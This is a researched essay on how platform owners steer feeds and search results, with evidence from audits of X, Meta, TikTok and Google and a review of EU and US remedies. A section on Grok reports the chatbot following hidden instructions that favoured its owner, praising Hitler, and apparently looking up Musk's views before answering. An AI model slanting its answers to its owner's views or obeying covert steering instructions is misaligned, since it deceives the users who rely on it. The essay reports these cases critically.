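The evidence that Musk steered content for political reasons is weaker than the evidence that he did so out of vanity. He endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared the performance of posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts before and after that date. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows Musk's growth relative to the other accounts.

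| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Musk's numbers grew more than the other accounts' on all three measures, and his advantage was largest in views, as one would expect if X had begun showing his posts to people who were less interested in him. But an endorsement on the day of an assassination attempt would also draw curious people who view posts without engaging with them. The comparison depends on the assumption that Musk's audience would have grown at the same rate as the others' without a change to the algorithm, which is doubtful because he had just become one of the campaign's main figures.

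The researchers also compared five prominent accounts from each party. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports that the Republican accounts gained about 952,000 extra views after the change, but that retweets showed no significant partisan difference. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the paper, thought it was hard to tell whether the pattern was "intentional or a quirk of a warped algorithm". *Friends as Sensors* (2026) reports that the quality of right-leaning news retweeted by well-connected accounts fell sharply in the same week as the change, but says its data could not show whether an algorithm was the cause. X did not answer questions about Graham and Andrejevic's work, so the claim of a political boost in July 2024 remains an inference.

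Audits of the feed provide stronger evidence of what users saw. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the election. An AI model operated each account according to a fixed personality, so the researchers knew its politics in advance. Right-leaning content made up 14.9% of the newest-first feed, and its share was 23% higher, in relative terms, in the ranked feed. The share of left-leaning content was no higher. The increase in right-leaning content was about the same for left-leaning accounts (22%) as for right-leaning ones (24.5%), so X was not just showing conservatives what they liked.

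Ranking for engagement could produce much of this pattern, even though it looks like deliberate steering by the owner. The ranked feed showed left-leaning accounts 80% more toxic posts and right-leaning accounts no more than before, and an engagement formula would favor posts that infuriate people on the left. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, describes a similar imbalance. But engagement doesn't explain why the ranked feed showed right-leaning accounts 17% fewer left-wing posts, since those should infuriate conservatives too.

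Efstratiou and colleagues found that both causes probably played a part in early 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how often an account stirred up conflict, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. Left-leaning accounts still lost some visibility after these controls. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, compared with about 48 expected from an even spread, and with 28 left-leaning accounts, compared with about 55 expected. An owner with a boosted account can therefore give one side more visibility just by using the platform, because the people he interacts with become more visible too.

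Journalists have found similar patterns. Fortune (2024) set up test accounts whose feeds filled with Musk's posts. When Fortune told X that one account was not interested in him, the number of his posts in its feed more than doubled. Two former employees said there was "no chance" that the feed would do this by itself. In Britain, Sky News used dummy accounts and found that X showed more right-wing content to users of every political leaning, according to GIJN's *X's Right-Wing Bias in UK, Tigray's Illicit Gold Rush*.

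French investigators may learn more because they can demand internal records. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor opened the investigation in May 2026 over alleged abuse of algorithms, after Musk failed to appear for questioning in April. The investigation has not yet established anything about how X ranks posts.

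### Meta's politics and Canada's news

Meta has mostly steered content openly. From 2021 it reduced the amount of politics in Facebook's feed, and in 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow, unless the user opted in. Zuckerberg had said that people didn't want politics to take over their feeds. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, he said people wanted political content back and that Meta would restore it. He also ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States, calling the fact-checkers "too politically biased", and loosened its rules on what people could post about immigration and gender.

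These are admissions of deliberate choices about what hundreds of millions of people see. The motive is less clear. Zuckerberg called the election a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech, but Trump had threatened him with prison the year before. When a reporter asked whether the threats had brought about the changes, Trump replied, "Probably." Meta's monopoly trial was also three months away. Zuckerberg most likely wanted to please a government that could hurt his company. If so, he steered content for commercial reasons unrelated to predicting anyone's clicks. That motive fits radical indifference less well than it fits Zuboff's own evidence that fear of Republican retaliation had shaped Facebook's earlier decisions.

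In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users, after Canada's Parliament passed the Online News Act that June to make large platforms pay news publishers. Meta openly explained that publishers chose to post their links and that it would not pay for them. Google, facing the same law, agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated a year later that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Only 22% of Canadians knew about the ban. Early traffic estimates from Similarweb, an analytics firm, showed no clear fall in Facebook use. Meta blocked left-wing and right-wing outlets alike, so it was not trying to spread an opinion. But a company that can remove professional news from a country's largest social network and lose few users has power over public knowledge,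 and that power depends little on behavioural surplus.

### TikTok and the Chinese government

In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the American service or see it banned. The government argued that China might obtain data on 170 million American users and that it might, through ByteDance, secretly use TikTok's ranking to influence them.

The evidence that China had used TikTok to manipulate content in the United States was thin. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing China had coerced TikTok into doing so, according to the federal appeals court that upheld the TikTok divestiture law in December 2024. But the government said ByteDance had acted on Chinese demands to censor content elsewhere, and the court noted that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction.

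The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, relying on the data argument. It held that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not rule on manipulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" If American owners have a right to choose what their platforms show, as *Moody* suggests, it is awkward to call the same choice manipulation when a foreign company makes it. The secrecy and a government's part in the choice are better grounds for objection.

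In 2023, researchers at the Network Contagion Research Institute tried to supply the missing evidence by counting hashtags. They found that subjects China's government dislikes, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen massacre, were far scarcer on TikTok than on Instagram, even allowing for Instagram's larger number of posts on ordinary subjects. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Instagram is much older. If a subject drew 1,000 posts a year on every existing app through 2017 and 500 a year afterwards, then by the end of 2023 an app that opened at the start of 2011 would have 10,000 posts and one that opened at the start of 2018 would have 3,000, even without any suppression.

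A later study by the same group avoided that problem. The researchers opened new accounts, searched for words such as "Uyghur" and "Tiananmen", and found that TikTok returned less content critical of China's government than Instagram or YouTube did. The critical videos drew more likes than the favourable ones, so engagement didn't seem to explain the difference. This is a proper audit and a reason for suspicion, but it covers only a handful of search terms, and the same results could come from a biased ranking or from China's supporters posting large numbers of videos. The group also found that heavy TikTok users had a more favourable view of China's human rights record, but this doesn't show that TikTok changed their minds.

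On American politics, the audits suggest a Republican tilt, which few people accused China of wanting. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) calculated what the feed would have looked like if TikTok had recommended videos in proportion to their likes, comments, plays and other public measures. None of the 48 versions came close to the observed tilt, and most would have favoured Democrats. But those measures leave out how long each viewer watched, which TikTok relies on heavily, so a commercial explanation remains possible.

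In a test in Germany by the campaign group Global Witness, both TikTok and X favoured content supporting the far-right party AfD (Mezha, 2025). Musk, who owns X, campaigned for the AfD, but he doesn't own TikTok. That both platforms promote content that draws engagement is a simpler explanation than deliberate steering, and Global Witness's researcher suggested it. TikTok replied that a few test accounts prove nothing.

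ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American service in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture took charge of moderation and said it would retrain the recommendation system on American users' data. Within days, users complained that videos critical of federal immigration agents were getting no views. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, which suggests a possible motive, but that and the timing don't establish that the new owners suppressed the videos.

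Users often suspect suppression when a video is popular with those who see it but reaches few people. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tested this reasoning on content about Trump and about Israel and Palestine. Oppositional content drew more likes, shares and saves per view, but there was no sign that it reached fewer people when whole accounts were compared. According to the paper, a platform could in principle demote whatever draws strong reactions. Detecting steering by TikTok's new owners will be even harder, because retraining a recommendation system changes what it shows even if nobody has a political aim.

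### Biased search results

A search engine's owner could steer users less noticeably by changing the order of results. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched an election on a mock search engine, which for some of them ranked pages favouring one candidate first. Biased rankings raised the number who would vote for the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and many participants noticed nothing odd.

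That figure is a proportional increase, so if 50 of 100 undecided voters already favour a candidate, a 20% effect raises the number to 60. The experiments are good evidence that ranking alone can influence voters, since the mock search engine needed no information about the participants. But the American participants were choosing between Australian politicians they knew little about, with one search engine as their only source. The overall effect was smaller in the Indian experiment, which used real voters during a real campaign.

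Epstein went further in 2019, when he told a Senate subcommittee that biased Google results had probably given Hillary Clinton at least 2.6 million votes in 2016. He had recorded the searches of 95 volunteers and judged that the results favoured Clinton. He estimated the votes by assuming that the effect he found in the laboratory would carry over to people who were also influenced by television, friends and their existing opinions. Even a correct estimate would not show that anyone at Google intended the result, because a ranking that favours established news outlets will also favour whichever candidate those outlets treat better. Google has denied ever altering its results to manipulate political opinion.

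Robertson later led an audit of 187 people's Google results. The political lean of the results varied with the query, and those at the top of the page leaned less to the left than those at the bottom, which would be unexpected if Google were trying to elect Democrats. Epstein's experiment shows what a search engine could do, but he only infers that Google has done it.

### Grok's instructions

A chatbot's operator can change its answers more directly than a feed's owner can change what people read. Before each conversation, the operator gives the model written instructions that users normally don't see. Anyone who can edit these instructions can change the chatbot's answers to millions of people within minutes, without retraining it or knowing anything about those people.

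Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X, provides the best-documented cases.

| Date | What Grok did | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee added it without approval | Document and admission |
| May 2025 | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Someone made an unauthorised change to its instructions | Admission of the change, inference about who and why |
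| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Faulty instructions made it too eager to echo users | Admission of the change, but not of any such aim |
| July 2025 | Looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions | It was trying to find out its maker's view, and xAI would correct this | Outside test, then admission |
| November 2025 | Ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers | Users had manipulated it | Public answers, inference about the cause |

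The South African case looks most like deliberate steering by an owner, since Musk, who grew up there, had often made the same claim. But xAI never named the person responsible. It later began publishing Grok's instructions, which was a real help to outsiders, though a company can still change a model through training without changing those instructions.

In the fourth case, the programmer Simon Willison discovered that Grok consulted Musk's views. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) calls this a "smoking gun", but Willison was more cautious. He found nothing in the instructions that told Grok to consult Musk, and guessed that the model did so because it could identify him as the owner of the company that made it. If so, a chatbot can come to defer to its owner without anyone ordering it to, much as Twitter's engineers may have done.

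Musk has also steered Grok openly. In July 2025, Grok's reply to a user was that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. In the next day's version, the answer was low birth rates, a frequent concern of his. The New York Times put the same political questions to successive versions and found that by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. The evidence of deliberate steering therefore includes both this audit and Musk's public promise, which is very close to an admission. The effect on users' opinions is less certain, since the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment had little effect in eight weeks.

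In January 2026 X published new ranking code, in which a language model similar to Grok predicts what each user will like and share. Musk presented the release as a victory for transparency, but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes specialists who disagree. The 2023 release had included the weights, so anyone could see that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. X withheld the new weights "for security reasons", and also withheld the trained model and its training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that the system's decisions were becoming hidden even from X's own engineers. There is no evidence that X has used the model to favour anybody, but if it did, outsiders might not find a line like "author_is_elon" in the code that would reveal it.

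### What restrains an owner

An owner who wants only money has reasons not to steer content. Unwanted posts drive users away, and a platform that takes sides may lose advertisers. Musk partly backed down in 2023, when users complained that his tweets had swamped their feeds.

Musk has ignored much larger costs, however. He said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November he crudely told departing advertisers to go away, and X later sued some of them. Iyer puts Musk's spending on Trump's 2024 campaign at more than $200 million. Someone willing to spend that much on an election may regard a platform's losses as another political expense. X also had no outside shareholders with enough votes to stop him.

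Public companies don't necessarily restrain their owners much better. Zuckerberg holds about 13% of Meta's shares but about 60% of the votes, and Google's founders also hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. If Zuckerberg made a decision that cost Meta $1 billion, he would lose about $130 million, and the other shareholders would bear the rest without being able to outvote him. An owner in this position can indulge his opinions at less cost to himself than if he owned the whole company. Zuckerberg seems to have used his freedom mainly to protect Meta's business, but nothing in the company's structure obliges him to.

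The main remaining restraint on owners is their audience, because steering content achieves nothing if users leave. More than 700,000 people moved to X's rival Bluesky within weeks of the 2024 US election, but they were a tiny fraction of X's users. Canadians kept using Facebook after it blocked news in Canada. The harder a platform is to leave, the more its owner can steer content without losing users. Doctorow's account of monopoly explains this better than Zuboff's account of data.

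## Remedies and the diagnosis behind each

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States are trying several remedies at once, each of which addresses only one supposed cause of the platforms' power. For example, a ban on collecting behavioural data would not have stopped Twitter's engineers from multiplying Musk's scores by 1,000, and a right to stay in touch with friends from a rival network would not stop a broker from selling lists of people who can't pay their debts.

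### Abolishing data extraction

Zuboff wants democracies to outlaw the "secret massive-scale extraction" of data about people. She thinks disinformation, manipulation and platform companies' hold over governments all result from this extraction, so moderation, fact-checking and warning labels come too late. She compares the problem to the Hydra, whose heads kept growing back until Hercules cut off the immortal one.

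Zuboff was once more open to regulation. Perrigo (2021), in *Shoshana Zuboff on Building an Internet That Lets Democracy Flourish*, quotes her as saying that the companies' systems "can be regulated" and that governments had barely tried. By 2022 she had decided that rules can't control a business that is fundamentally harmful. In her July 2026 essay, she cites child labour and slavery as practices that societies abolished.

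Child labour is a doubtful precedent for choosing abolition over regulation. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under 13 to nine hours a day, and created inspectors to enforce both rules. The Act banned these mills from employing a child like the seven-year-old in Zuboff's earlier comparison, but it only limited the hours of a ten-year-old, which is the kind of rule she dismisses. Later laws shortened the hours and raised the minimum age.

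The analogy to child labor also covers only part of Zuboff's case. Employing a small child is wrong in itself, so a ban ends the wrong. The same would be true of taking private experience without consent, if that is also wrong in itself. But she treats disinformation as an effect of extraction, and the effect might outlast a ban. A platform that kept no records on individuals could still rank posts by their total number of comments, which would still favor posts that start fights.

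Zuboff also leaves unclear how much she would ban. The word "secret" suggests that companies could still collect data openly from people who agree, and in the 2021 interview she said people should have the right to decide what becomes data. On that reading, abolition is a strict consent rule. If she means that consent makes no difference, as with child labor, she would have to forbid people to share data even when they want to.

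Search would survive a ban most easily, because Google can choose ads based on the query. Other services could choose ads based on the content around them, as magazines do. The sales house of the Dutch public broadcaster NPO stopped using tracking for its online ads in January 2020 and reported that revenue in each of the first two months was more than 60% higher than a year earlier. But it also stopped sharing that revenue with advertising middlemen, and a television programme is a better clue to what viewers might buy than a feed of friends' photographs.

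Users could also pay a fee. Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion comes to about $57 a year, or just under $5 a month, for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use its apps daily. In the 13-country study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 81% of Facebook users refused $5 to give up the site for a month. A $5 fee would therefore drive away at least the other fifth, and probably many more, since people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The poorest would leave first. But a company that charges everyone the same fee has less reason to keep them scrolling, an advantage that a ban on tracking alone would not bring.

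### Data protection and "pay or consent"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, shares Zuboff's moral premise that people should have a say in how companies use records of their lives. Unlike her, its drafters assumed that people can bargain with companies over that use. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and it may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose.

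For five years Meta avoided asking Europeans to consent to personalised ads. It first argued that the ads were part of its contract with users, and Ireland's regulator fined it €390 million in January 2023. It then claimed a "legitimate interest" in showing them. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made both arguments hard to sustain, but added that a company could offer an equivalent service to people who refuse consent, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

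Meta took up the offer in November 2023, letting Europeans either accept tracking or pay €9.99 a month, and more if they signed up on a phone. In the previous quarter Meta had earned about $19 per European user, or some $6 a month, so the fee was well above the average income it replaced (though that average includes poorer countries outside the EU). The privacy group noyb cited a seller of similar subscriptions who said that 99.9% of visitors accept tracking when the alternative costs €1.99 a month. According to noyb, surveys find that only 3% to 10% of people want to be tracked. If those figures are roughly right, most people who "consent" do so to avoid paying.

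Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2024 that large platforms should usually also offer a free version with less tracking. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for originally making users choose between paying and accepting personalised ads. By then Meta had lowered the price and added a free option with less personalised ads. That December the Commission announced that Meta would give users a clearer choice between the two free versions from January 2026.

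Those who see monopoly as the main problem have a strong objection to data rules. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that just after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies for their European visitors, but the market for these services became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Most of the drop in the number of companies had reversed by the end of the year. A large company that collects data on its own services and can afford lawyers may suffer less from a privacy law than its smaller rivals do.

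The EU is now loosening some of these rules. In November 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, presented Zuboff with an award for her book in Berlin. Six years later her Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission said it would save €5 billion by 2029.

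Member states agreed their position on the data rules on 21 October 2026. They would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but make it easier to train AI on such data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose groups were far apart that month, as Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. In *KI*, a statement on a leaked draft, noyb called the plan "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies. Zuboff made the same charge against Google's early use of search logs.

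### Rules on ranking

The Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on a different diagnosis, that the harm lies in how platforms choose what to show and in nobody outside being able to check. Since August 2023 it has imposed these duties, among others, on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- They must publish the main criteria they use to rank content.
- They must offer a version of each feed that is not based on profiling, meaning predictions made from a user's personal data.
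- They must assess each year the risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and children, and take steps to reduce them.
- They must give approved researchers data for studying those risks.

A platform's published criteria can reveal very little about how it ranks posts. In the first section's example, post A ranked above post B when comments counted as much as likes, but below it when comments counted 15 times as much. If the platform disclosed only that it considers likes and comments, the disclosure would be the same for both systems.

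Few public figures exist on how many Europeans choose the feed without profiling. The closest evidence comes from the American X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of whom were already using the newest-first feed. X makes that feed easy to choose by putting it on a tab at the top of the screen, but platforms can make the choice much harder. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep the alternative feed once they had chosen it, because its apps kept returning them to the ranked one.

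A right that few people use also changes little for everyone else. If 5% of Facebook's users switched and, like participants in the 2020 experiment, saw 43% fewer uncivil posts, exposure to incivility across all users would fall by about 2%. Those who switched would probably also see more posts from untrustworthy sources, as the participants did. The right gives people some worthwhile control over their feeds, but it is a weak remedy for public misinformation.

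Access to data may matter more in the long run. The detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 let researchers request the results of platforms' own A/B tests. Those results could help settle whether systems trained on engagement gain by changing people's tastes, or how much a new set of weights increases hostility. But researchers can see only what a company chose to test and record, and data about past tests cannot replace an experiment that measures what users believe.

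Enforcement has been slow and has mostly concerned other duties.

| Platform | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of ads, and barriers to researchers | €120 million fine in December 2025, which X is challenging |
| Meta | Reporting illegal posts and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments in November 2026, and no fine |
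| Meta | Endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding in July 2026 |
| Meta | Scam ads | Preliminary finding on 3 December 2026 |
| TikTok | Safety of minors | Accusation by the Commission in July 2026 |
| TikTok | The "rabbit hole effect" of its feed | Preliminary finding in November 2026 |

In July, the Commission approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). The largest DSA fine as of that month was €550 million, imposed on the shopping site AliExpress over counterfeit and unsafe goods (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). The two cases closest to Zuboff's concerns are the July case against Meta's recommendations and the case against TikTok's feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Neither has led to a final decision yet, so how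 a feed redesigned under the DSA would affect its users is still unknown.

The scam-ad case shows a weakness in letting companies assess their own risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), these ads appeared billions of times in the EU, and the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta had identified the problem in each one. It also earns money from the ads, and a duty to write reports does not remove that incentive. If the Commission imposes a fine, which can be up to 6% of worldwide turnover, that might remove it.

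### Making platforms easier to leave

Anyone who shares Doctorow's diagnosis will want people to have alternatives to the dominant platforms. American courts have mostly declined to break up Google and Meta, but interoperability, the ability of rival services to exchange messages or posts, could weaken the companies' hold on users without a break-up. The woman in the earlier example gained $20 from a better network but lost $50 because her friends stayed behind. If the two networks had to exchange posts, she could switch and gain the $20 without losing the $50.

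The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties have applied since March 2024, requires Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger to rival messaging services that request it, and Google to share search data with competitors. It doesn't require Facebook or Instagram to exchange posts with other services. WhatsApp opened its first connections in Europe in November 2025, to two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, two established rivals, had said they didn't want to connect because they feared for their users' privacy.

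The Commission has also used ordinary competition law to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants, which Meta had first banned and then charged for access. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta must restore the earlier terms for up to three years while the investigation continues. The order addresses a real barrier, because a chatbot cannot compete if users cannot reach it.

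People may stay with Google more because they haven't tried other search engines than because they lack options. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and other economists required some Google users to choose a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid other users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted wanted to keep using it afterwards. A screen that asks people to choose a search engine, which European law favours, may therefore achieve little by itself.

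Privacy is the main objection to interoperability on a social network. If a user moves to another service, her friends' posts must be transferred to a company they never chose. Cambridge Analytica's data came through an interface Facebook had opened to outside apps, which let an app collect information about its users' friends. Competition can also make feeds more dependent on predicting engagement, as happened when Meta responded to TikTok.

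### Letting users choose who ranks

A more radical version separates the ranking from the platform, so that a user can keep her account and friends but choose someone else to rank her feed. The proposal fits both the monopoly diagnosis and the evidence about steering, since a platform's owner can't multiply the scores of his own posts in a feed that someone else runs.

X's rival Bluesky has worked this way since 2023. Anyone can set up a server that follows Bluesky's public stream of posts and ranks them by any rule to create a feed. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky requests an ordered list of posts from the server, then fetches and displays them. People have built tens of thousands of these feeds. One, Quiet Posters, shows posts from accounts the user follows that seldom post. It would solve the problem of the woman whose sister's photographs disappear beneath 500 news stories a day.

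Bluesky shows that the arrangement is technically workable, at least where nearly all posts are public. Facebook would have to send outside rankers posts meant only for friends. Running a server also costs money, and many of Bluesky's feeds depend on volunteers. Rankers who sell advertising to cover their costs will have the same reason as Facebook to favour whatever keeps people looking.

Nobody can measure the effect of these feeds by comparing Bluesky's users with X's, because both groups chose their platform. The best available evidence comes from Stray and colleagues, whose alternative rankers slightly narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. But the researchers assigned those rankers, and people choosing for themselves might prefer rankers that are less good for them or, as Milli and colleagues' results suggest, more one-sided.

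### Liability for addictive design

American plaintiffs have instead argued that endless scrolling and autoplay are product defects. Their argument depends on the claim that a company that makes money from attention will keep people using its product longer than is good for them, and not on behavioural surplus, monopoly or the content of any video.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube and awarded $6 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes a verdict a day earlier in New Mexico, where the state had accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. Meta and YouTube have appealed the Los Angeles verdict, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

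Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, so a single verdict of that size is trivial to it. A thousand of them would total $6 billion, enough to give the company a reason to take an engineer's warning about a feature seriously. Liability could therefore change the companies' incentives without a regulator having to decide what a good feed looks like. Its effect on design is still unknown, and one jury's finding about one young woman doesn't establish how much these features harm users in general.

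The main objection is that design and content are hard to separate, because endless scrolling is addictive only when the content is engaging. If the harm depends on the videos, a company that fears lawsuits may remove lawful material about depression or sex, including material that helps people. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and they offer little to someone who complains that her feed has made her neighbours angrier.

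The EU is planning rules that would apply in advance. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would forbid online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", with fines of up to 6% of turnover in some cross-border cases. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a related proposal for children, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their binding provisions. Parliament and the member states must still agree on both.

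Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal includes an off switch for addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that the proposal still leaves too much to users. The objection seems right about switches, because a switch in a settings menu helps only people who go looking for it. Apple's tracking prompt, by contrast, cost Meta billions because Apple showed it to everyone.

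The proposal also restricts advertising less than its planners had considered. It would ban ads based on profiling when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the viewer is a minor, or when the profile uses sensitive data such as health records. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, which the article on advertising omits. That article might therefore not cover ads aimed at adults in a low mood, which Facebook's 2017 document suggested were possible, though the general ban on manipulation might still cover them.

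### Control passing to governments

Every remedy that takes a decision away from a platform's owner gives it to someone else. The DSA requires platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse", a phrase broad enough to cover both forged election notices and a popular campaign against the government. The Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, is a political body that also proposes legislation. So far it has fined X for poor transparency, not for the opinions on the site. To find that a feed harms public debate, the Commission would have to say what healthy debate looks like.

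The American government has taken the owner's side. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the government will join the challenge to X's fine. It also repeatedly delayed enforcing the 2024 law against TikTok while it arranged a sale. The sale moved control of the American feed from a Chinese company to a group that includes Oracle, whose co-founder is an ally of the president. This may have reduced China's influence, but it gave Americans no more say over what TikTok shows them. Texas tried to stop platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, but the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody* went against the attempt.

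Some remedies give officials much less room to favour their friends. Zuboff argues that a ban on extraction would be neutral about content and so would not threaten free expression, which is one of the best points in its favour. A duty to exchange posts is also neutral about content. A minister would find it harder to pressure thousands of independent rankers than one chief executive with a monopoly case pending, provided that most people don't use the same two or three rankers.
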